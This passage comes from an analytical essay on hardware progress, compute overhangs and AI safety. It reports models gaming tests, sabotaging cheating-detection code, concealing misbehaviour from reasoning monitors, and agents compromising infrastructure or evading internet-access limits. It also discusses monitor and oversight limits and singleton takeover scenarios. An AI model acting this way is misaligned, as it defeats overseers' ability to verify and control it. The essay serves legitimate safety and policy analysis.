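| Simulated evolution, Bostrom's lowest estimate | 3 × 10³⁸ | 10,000 years |
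| Simulated evolution, Cotra's anchor | 10⁴¹ | 3 million years |

Someone who owned this machine would have had little reason to replay evolution when training a network was so much cheaper.

A well-designed search might need far less computing than evolution did. Natural selection didn't specifically favour intelligence, and most of the animals it worked on were the likes of worms and insects. A programmer could select for intelligence directly. To finish within a year on Anissimov's machine, the search would have to be 3 million times as efficient as evolution. But the programmer could reach that efficiency only by knowing which designs to start from and which tests to set, so the search would be much less unguided than Anissimov feared.

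The anchor could also be too low. It leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Carl Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on almost no others. So evolution on Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky, and a computer repeating it might need many attempts.

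Anissimov's worry about the results of such a search has better support. Yudkowsky noted that evolved code does what its programmer asked most of the time in the conditions tested, but may do something else as well. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, found a harmless example in the 1990s when he evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but it stopped working properly when Thompson disabled a few components that had no wired connection to the output. The circuit relied on physical quirks of the chip that no engineer would have used on purpose.

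### Scaling up learning

Training a neural network also uses computing power in place of understanding, and this approach has been far more successful. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make good use of computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. In chess, large-scale search beat programs that tried to capture how strong players think. General methods that relied on computation later prevailed in Go, speech recognition and computer vision too.

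Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computing. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but within a few years computing is much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. He advised researchers to favour such methods, while Bostrom had described much the same preference as a possible danger.

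DeepMind's Go programs followed this pattern. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned from games between people. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described the following year, learned only by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat that version 100 games to none.

Language models gave stronger evidence because they gained abilities their developers hadn't designed. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute grows by a factor of more than a million. OpenAI then trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token and had needed no theory of translation or arithmetic.

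The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Image-recognition networks, for instance, worked well partly because people had designed them to detect an object wherever it appeared in a picture. Later work partly supports him. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of data they used. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and outperformed a model with 280 billion trained with about the same compute. If compute for leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, better algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a log scale.

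So developers have needed to understand a lot, but mostly about how to train a network efficiently. From this they can infer little about what the finished network has learned or how it will act in an unfamiliar situation. Premise 1 is therefore only half right about modern AI, because compute has let developers do without much understanding of the finished system but not without skill in training it.

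### Opaque systems trained on human text

The early writers were right that opaque systems would come to dominate AI. In 2008, neural networks were one technique among many, and Yudkowsky already objected that their users had no idea how the networks reached decisions. He feared that researchers would end up with mature, powerful methods that they could not use to build Friendly AI without redoing the last three decades of work. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their developers still can't read a system's goals from its weights.

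These writers were less accurate about how the systems would learn. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler recalled that people who thought about advanced AI in earlier years didn't know what it would look like, and that they pictured developments in logic and in kinds of machine learning unlike modern deep learning.

In particular, they didn't expect AI to learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In the search that Anissimov described, the programmer's test would have been the only source of human values. A language model learns to predict text that includes promises, apologies, moral arguments and medical advice, so it picks up a good deal about what people mean by honesty or harm before anyone tries to make it behave well.

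Training on human feedback can improve a model's behaviour with relatively little compute. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and training then rewarded answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. For the full-sized model, the last stage of this training took less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had originally used to train GPT-3.

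But a model can know what people value without acting on it. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that an AI might know exactly what its programmers meant and be indifferent to it. An AI that follows instructions in ordinary conversations could have learned to please the people who rate it, and most of the time it would behave the same as one that cared about what people value.

Developers have also been adding more reinforcement learning, which is closer to the trial and error that worried Bostrom. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to cheat on tests while training on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail.

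Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in late 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved badly in other situations. They had given the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, the model tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour. Training on human text therefore reduces Anissimov's problem, but large amounts of reinforcement learning could bring some of it back.

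### What compute buys for safety

Premise 4 can now be tested, because most safety methods run on the same chips as the models they are meant to make safe. If Yudkowsky was right, extra compute should not make these methods work better.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is one of the most direct tests. It concerns how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are. As a stand-in for this problem, researchers have a weak model teach a stronger one. They measure how much of the gap between the two the strong model makes up:

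share recovered = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model).

A share of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no lasting damage. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. They recovered 0.97 of the gap after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost roughly $18,000.

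The copies progressed so quickly partly because a computer could score every idea immediately. Many safety problems have no such score. The best method also worked less well elsewhere, recovering 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics problems but only 0.47 on programming. When Anthropic tried it on one of its production models, it brought no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to use that answer and ignored the weak teacher. The experiment is good evidence that compute can speed up some safety research, but AI systems that can do this can also speed up capabilities research.

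Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, also use a lot of compute. A network doesn't usually store a concept in a single place, so its internal numbers are hard to read directly. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large list. Many features correspond to something recognisable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet with this method, including some related to deception and to security flaws in code. Anthropic noted that finding all the model's features this way would take far more compute than it took to train the model.

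Cheaper chips would help with that, but they would also let developers train larger models, which probably have more features to find. Spending more on interpretability also doesn't always improve safety. In 2024, Google DeepMind built a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, using about 15% as much compute as it had taken to train Gemma 2 9B. The next year, the company's researchers reported that a much simpler method that needed less compute was better at detecting harmful requests, and they gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

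Compute gives more predictable results when developers use it to screen what a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two extra models that check a chatbot's conversations for attempts to get dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that other models had written. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while the cost of running the chatbot rose by 23.7%. This screening protects against people who misuse a model, but it would do much less against a model with harmful goals of its own.

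Developers can also watch for bad intentions in the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Baker and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning and actions, and it caught 95% of the cheating they were looking for, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions. But when they trained the monitored model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. More training compute can therefore weaken this safeguard if developers use it to make the reasoning look good.

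Extra computing can sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length. A developer could replace a large model with a smaller one that thinks for longer, which would perform about as well and be easier to monitor but cost more to run. Cheaper chips would reduce this safety tax. Developers would still have to choose to pay it, and they could instead spend the savings on making the larger model think for longer.

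Whether compute keeps helping as AI improves depends on the gap in ability between the AI and its supervisor. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied this using four games in which a weaker model tried to supervise a stronger one, with the models rated like chess players. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess would give the better player a score of about 91%, the supervisor succeeded 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% to 14% in the other three games. Cheap compute leaves the gap unchanged if it improves the supervisor and the supervised model equally, but widens it if developers use most of the compute to train their strongest model.

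Companies don't always give safety research the compute they promise. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It broke up the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its promised share.

So Yudkowsky was wrong that computing power doesn't help with safety at all. It is harder to say whether it helps enough. Suppose that safety research needs another S years at its present pace, and that a hardware gain brings advanced AI forward by a years. If the gain also makes safety research g times as fast, the research now takes S/g years. The hardware gain leaves safety research no further behind if S − S/g is at least a, which means that

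g ≥ S / (S − a).

At current growth rates, a thousandfold hardware gain would bring advanced AI forward by about 2.6 years. If safety needs ten more years of work, the gain would have to speed up safety research by a factor g of at least 10/7.4, or only 35%, to make up for the lost time. If developers had stopped raising their budgets, the gain would bring AI forward by 4.8 years, and safety research would have to go almost twice as fast.

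That is a lower bar than the early writers' argument suggests. But S might rise, since there will be more safety work to do if the extra compute leads developers to use methods they understand less well or to build much more capable systems. In the same example, if S rose from 10 years to 15, safety research would have to go about twice as fast instead of 35% faster. The brute-force argument now depends mainly on how much safety work cheap compute adds, and much less on whether compute can help with that work.

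### Whether sooner is worse

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable, after considering whether advanced AI might be worth having early even if cheap computing leaves less time for safety work. He thought AI would be safer if it came later, mainly because researchers would have had longer to work out how to control it and society might have become more peaceful and better at cooperating.

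Bostrom distinguished between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a certain situation, and step risks, which come from a single transition. Creating superintelligence may be mostly a step risk, whose size depends on how well people have prepared. Superintelligence could protect humanity from many state risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Bostrom thought these state risks were low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger.

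A simple model compares going ahead with advanced AI now with waiting a year. Let p be the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe if it arrives now, and let d be how much another year of preparation would reduce that chance. Let m be the chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe during the year. Going ahead now succeeds with probability 1 − p, and waiting succeeds with probability (1 − m)(1 − p + d). When m is small, waiting is better if d is greater than about m(1 − p).

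The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. That leaves about 7% for all other causes, or 0.07% a year. If p is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.06 percentage points, so waiting would be a mistake only if preparation were nearly useless.

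Bostrom and Yudkowsky both also wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a safe superintelligence could help people deal with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help make AI safe. By this reasoning, it would be worse for nanocomputers to arrive first, because people would face the dangers of nanotechnology and then be able to build AI by brute force.

#### Other existential risks

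Kenzi Amodei argued in *Superintelligence 27* that Bostrom may have put the other risks too low. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation, so something must make it extremely unlikely that a star will give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. This obstacle, called the Great Filter, might be in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in the future, in which case most civilisations like ours fail.

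Amodei pointed out that the filter is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom feared, because an AI that took over from its makers and colonised the universe would be as visible as they would have been. The silence would then be a reason to worry more about disasters that come before AI, including ones nobody has thought of. That would raise m in the model above. If m were 1% a year instead of 0.07%, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by 0.8 percentage points.

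Others in the reading group objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising anything, so AI could be the filter after all. One participant thought that the known risks don't look deadly enough to account for much of the filter, which makes it more likely that the filter is in the past. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, gives another reason for doubt. It found that scientists are so uncertain about how often life and intelligence arise that there is a substantial chance humanity is alone in the observable universe. The lack of any sign of aliens is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to humanity.

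Amodei also questioned Bostrom's view that computers were already good enough for most of the ways they could help people communicate and deliberate. People in the 1800s or the 1960s could have wrongly thought the same about their own machines. This is a fair reason to expect unforeseen benefits from better hardware, but it doesn't show whether those benefits would make AI safer.

#### People now alive

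Speed looks more attractive to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist. Almost all of them will die within a century without radical advances in medicine, which a superintelligence might be able to make. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that faster hardware probably seems desirable from this point of view.

He developed the idea in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He argues that developing superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like playing Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people can expect to live about 1,400 years if superintelligence goes well. Someone with 40 years left would then live longer on average by going ahead whenever the chance of survival is above 40/1,400, or about 2.9%, so a 97% chance of catastrophe would be acceptable by this measure.

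This result compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, but cheaper chips only change when it arrives. For a one-year delay, m in the model above becomes the share of living people who die during that year, about 0.75%. If p is 20%, the delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.6 percentage points, which is ten times the threshold that applies to humanity's long-term survival.

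People who hold these two views can therefore disagree even when they accept the same facts. Suppose 20 years of preparation would lower the risk from 20% to 10%, or half a percentage point a year. Someone concerned with humanity's whole future should want to wait, while someone who counts only the lives of people now alive should want to go ahead. A thousandfold hardware gain that brought AI forward by 2.6 years would then be bad by the first standard and slightly good by the second.

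In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He says he is 58 and would like to reach 65 without being killed by AI. The calculation that accepts a 97% chance of extinction treats every death as lost years of life. It would equally accept a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and most people would reject that plan. They also care about their children and about whether humanity continues, which moves them towards the more patient view.

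Bostrom does not claim to have settled the matter. He says at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse which timing minimises existential risk, but left this out because the paper was already so long. He adds that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

The case for speed also depends on people having no other way to live much longer. Grace noted in *Superintelligence 27* that once people have a modest chance of greatly extending their lives through another technology, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe. They should then be more careful about trading safety for speed, even if they care only about people now alive.

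The people who decide whether to launch a system may also accept more risk than everyone else would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the overall risk, because they could lead someone to launch a system that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous.

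The timing of a delay also matters. In 2014, Bostrom expected trial and error to play only a small part in learning to control AI, so a year of thinking would help even before anyone had built the systems. But almost all the safety results above came from experiments on working models, and researchers could not have run those experiments ten years earlier. A year spent studying a highly capable system before releasing it is probably worth more than a year spent waiting for it to exist. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. If developers did pause, cheap chips that bring the system forward might reduce safety only a little, but a developer with a competitor close behind would find it much harder to pause.

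## Unused computing power and the speed of the transition

Better hardware could make the arrival of advanced AI sudden as well as early. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) consider a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling but no one has found the algorithms for human-like intelligence. When someone finds them, there could be a "computing overhang", a huge amount of cheap computing power already available to run human-level AIs.

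Chips could improve for decades, and people could buy them for games, films and web searches, before anyone knows what program would produce a general AI. The research group that finds the program could then copy it onto existing chips in minutes. Muehlhauser and Bostrom thought that AIs could quickly outnumber people this way, and that each might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

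The size of an overhang is the hardware available divided by the hardware the first system needs. If the stock of suitable chips triples every year, as the stock of AI chips did in 2025, and developers find the method for building the system five years after there are enough chips to run it, the overhang is 3⁵, or 243-fold.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examined the common argument that cheap human-level processing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg summarised their reply in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence, and better software often produced larger gains than better hardware did. This suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights and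 slow experiments, each of which built on the last. In that case, 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

They argued that if hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving few chips for copies. The AI can then grow only as fast as the supply of hardware, even if it helps to design the chips. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving long after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI, so the eventual breakthrough will come with a large overhang. An early transition should therefore be fairly gradual and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

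The scenario of a sudden transition assumes that developers leave useful hardware unused until they find the right method. They haven't done so since about 2012. Neural networks worked better with more chips, so developers bought more, and the largest training runs now cost a large share of the money a company can raise. A system built this way will already be using much of the hardware its developer can get.

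An overhang could still exist if a much more efficient method remains undiscovered. Chess had one, since a 1994 personal computer could have played as well as Deep Blue if Stockfish had existed then. If LeCun is right that today's models lack essential ideas, the industry is building an overhang now by filling data centres with chips bought for the wrong method.

### How many copies

Take a hypothetical agent whose network uses a trillion weights for each token, so that a token takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a chip that is generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory, so assume it achieves a tenth of that. It then produces

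10¹⁴ / (2 × 10¹²) = 50 tokens a second,

which is about 15 times as fast as a person speaks. One agent that never stops therefore needs one H100, although in practice a group of chips would hold the network and serve many agents together.

Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, enough for 20 million of these agents. With ten times the hardware there could be 200 million. If the stock keeps tripling each year, that will take just over two years. The answer depends heavily on how much computing each agent uses:

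| Hardware per agent | Agents on 20 million H100s | Agents on 200 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of an H100 (a network a tenth the size) | 200 million | 2 billion |
| One H100 | 20 million | 200 million |
| 100 H100s (an agent that tries 100 lines of reasoning at once) | 200,000 | 2 million |

If each agent needed one chip, the stock of 20 million chips would have to grow 400-fold before agents outnumbered the world's eight billion people. That would take about five and a half years if the stock tripled every year. But agents could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so 20 million of them would work as many hours as 84 million full-time employees.

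Nobody controls all these chips, and few of them are idle. A developer with a tenth of the 12 to 16 million chips that were probably running at the end of 2025 could have run about 1.4 million agents, but only by taking those chips away from its customers and researchers. To get more, it would have had to outbid other companies, which would have raised the price. "Unused" computing power is mostly in use for something less valuable, and the speed of the transition depends partly on how quickly the owner of a new system can get hold of it.

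More copies also do less than proportionally more, since a million agents may all be waiting for the same experiment to finish.

Software can enlarge an overhang without any new chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts with 30,000 AIs that match the best human experts and think 30 times as fast. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each much more capable and thinking four times as fast. Better algorithms alone could turn the 30,000 AIs into 30 million superintelligent researchers. This illustration depends on finding a millionfold improvement, but it shows that the number of chips today doesn't firmly limit the number of copies.

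### The cluster that trained the model

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with only enough hardware to train a model could still run many copies of it afterward. Shulman and Sandberg had expected a developer limited by hardware to have little computing power left over for copies.

Suppose a network has N weights and the developer trains it on D tokens in T seconds. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so the cluster works at 6ND/T FLOP/s. Running the network takes 2N FLOP per token. Once training is over, the same cluster can produce

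(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

If each agent produces s tokens a second, the cluster can run 3D/(Ts) agents. With 60 trillion tokens of training data, a 100-day run and agents that produce 50 tokens a second, it can run about 420,000 agents. Chips usually achieve a smaller fraction of their peak speed when they generate text than when they train. If that fraction is a quarter as large, the number of agents falls to about 100,000.

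For a network with a trillion weights, this run would need roughly 100,000 H100s, which is a realistic number. Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that there were plans to bring four times as many online (PC Gamer, *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, 2026).

The number of weights and the speed of the chips both cancel out of the formula. If a developer had ten times the computing power and scaled up its model and training data equally, it would train a network about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as many tokens, and the cluster could then run about 3.2 times as many copies of the larger network. So even a developer that spends all its money on training will end up with a large workforce of AI copies, whether or not the rest of the world has spare chips.

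This makes the transition abrupt only if the new model can do important work that the previous one couldn't, because the cluster could already run a similar number of copies of the previous model. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say when the transition begins, because the cluster already runs many copies of the new model during training.

OpenAI's use of its own agents has grown quickly but not instantly. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The agents still needed supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

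### Less time, fewer winners

A large overhang shortens the transition, which makes it more likely that one project will become what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single power that no rival can challenge. If the leading project is six months ahead and the transition takes three months, the leader will finish before the next project begins. The two projects' transitions would mostly overlap if each took three years. *Superintelligence 27* treats an outcome with several competing powers as bad, and a singleton would at least have no rival to race against.

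An overhang speeds up the transition, which gives people less time to respond. If finding and correcting a serious fault takes two months, there is time for twelve corrections in a two-year transition but none in a one-month transition. An overhang also makes it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. An AI that needs only a hundred chips could run in thousands of places, whereas one that fills the largest data centre in the world could run in very few.

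A singleton is an advantage only if there is reason to expect a good one. Sandberg warned that a sharp transition gives a strong advantage to whoever moves first, and therefore a reason to compromise on safety. An overhang would then make a singleton more likely, but also make it more likely that its builders had been careless. Even a well-controlled system could be a disaster if the wrong people controlled it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, just as a misaligned AI could.

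### The case against pausing

Altman also turned Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion into a strategy, using the overhang as a reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow move from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. Shorter timelines seemed to make coordination easier, and they would probably lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang".

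A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this plan would create the overhang Altman claimed to fear. Lovely doubted that anyone would raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a forum version of the article, thought the plan invalidated the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy. Lovely later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

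Some participants in the LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article defended the chip plan. They argued that developers who use each new chip immediately will discover problems gradually, and that the dangerous case is a world full of idle hardware. A participant who worked on AI chips added that the chips are so specialised that a very different kind of network might not run well on them. That participant may be right, though GPUs were designed for graphics and turned out to suit neural networks very well. Another participant replied that building more chips is an odd way to limit their number.

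In a thought experiment from the same discussion, everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years. AGI arrives 20 years later, but the takeoff is exactly as fast because nobody has built any chips during that time. Delay enlarges an overhang only if hardware keeps improving while AI doesn't. Someone who wants a slow takeoff should therefore speed up progress in algorithms and slow down progress in chips, whereas OpenAI was speeding up both.

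One LessWrong reader also questioned whether the overhang was small in 2023. The reader argued that developers were still spending far less on compute than they could have, so an AGI built then would have had plenty of room to expand. Spending on AI chips later surged without any AGI to justify it, which supports this argument.

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for five years, and developers then return to the recent pace, at which effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and budgets stay the same, developers will be able to buy 5.4 times as much compute when the ban ends. At the recent pace, that gain would take ln 5.4 / ln 15 = 0.62 years, so the ban still delays AI by almost four and a half years.

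The outcome is worse if companies keep buying chips to run their existing models. If the compute available for a training run grew fivefold a year during a five-year ban, it would be 3,125 times as large when the ban ended. Developers could then make up three of the five years of lost progress almost at once. If researchers also kept improving algorithms at the old rate, developers could make up all five years, and the ban would have turned steady progress into a sudden jump.

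### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for this kind of jump in other technologies. It examined several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of discontinuous progress. The pattern it looked for was a steady trend interrupted by something external, then rapid growth back to the old trend as developers used inputs that had kept improving.

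The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend and then stalled again. Optical cables fit the expected curve better, with a pause and then a full recovery. But that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at the same time.

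AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And it reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly. AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced GPUs, so a ban on AI would slow GPU development.

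That last reason applies strongly to a ban on all AI but only weakly to a ban on training alone. Jet engines kept improving during the long gap in land speed records because airlines and air forces wanted them. Similarly, if companies could still sell access to existing models, they would keep buying chips. AI Impacts concluded that progress after a pause would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. That is a reasonable default, but a ban that still allowed inference would resemble its one partial exception more than its usual case.

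### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have since paused some of their own training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training and restored it with restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In August, OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold while it did smaller ones. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

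A second restriction followed early evidence on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under OpenAI's safety rules. The company moved Astra into more secure environments, and over the next week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The Next Web took these figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis and that the total fell by about 2%. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record that month.

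Researchers moved the chips to other models within days, so unused chips did not accumulate. There is also no clear sign of progress catching up, because it is hard to tell whether it fell behind. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the restrictions could delay the model's release, but nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have come out.

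These pauses were also far too short to test the overhang argument. OpenAI's computing capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, so it would grow by about 5% in two weeks and 16% between 20 July and 28 August. A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause also covered running OpenAI's most capable models with tools. That would make it a better test, because OpenAI would have fewer other uses for its chips, but the allocation figures predate it.

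Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause affected only part of its training, so its chips probably went to other work too. Anthropic had earlier made a broader promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it withdrew this commitment in February 2026.

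A partial pause may still improve safety, because an experiment on a weaker model is usually less dangerous than the same experiment on the strongest one. But it doesn't stop researchers from learning things they can later apply to the strongest model, and it gives the company no reason to buy fewer chips.

### Capping compute and hardware research

Altman suggested in a 2023 essay that the most advanced developers might eventually agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. Such a limit could create an overhang. If developers could afford to increase their training compute fivefold each year but agreed to only double it, the gap between what they could afford and what they used would widen 2.5-fold a year. After five years it would be almost 100-fold, and any developer that left the agreement could jump ahead.

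The size of that jump depends on how many chips there are. A country with 200,000 H100s, which is 1% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 72 days if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. With ten times as many chips, it would need about a week. Other countries would have that long to notice and respond. Export controls change which countries have the chips, but they don't solve this problem for the countries that have them.

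Some proposals therefore cover hardware too. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and let inspectors check its use. The coalition would also track new chips and restrict research on better training algorithms and better AI chips.

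The ban would apply to any training run that uses more than 1/500 of the computing power used to train Grok 4. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need five years to reach that limit, so the thresholds for clusters and training runs are reasonably consistent.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a system and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running it. The second limit directly restricts how many copies can run. It equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, enough for 100,000 of the hypothetical agents above.

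Better algorithms would weaken any fixed cap. If they improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve after about four years what takes 10²⁶ today. A treaty could lower the cap every year or restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes. But that research would be harder to monitor than hardware, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, while researchers can share an idea for a better algorithm by email.

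One LessWrong participant objected that a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP lasting a decade or more would make it easy for a rogue developer to suddenly build a far more powerful AI than anyone else had. This is a serious problem for a cap on training alone. Limits on chips reduce it if they last as long as the training cap. If a government allowed chip production to resume first, perhaps because chips have so many other uses, unused computing power would build up again before the cap was lifted.

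Hardware limits would also take compute away from safety work. The Next Web reports that OpenAI already uses about 20% extra compute to monitor its models. Researchers also need chips to test new safeguards. A treaty could exempt this work, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable, which often involves the same experiments.

The largest obstacle is political. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it. In 2010, Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law and immediately asked who would want to. Chip makers, cloud companies and their investors have much more to lose now than then.

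## Who gains from cheaper hardware, leaders or newcomers

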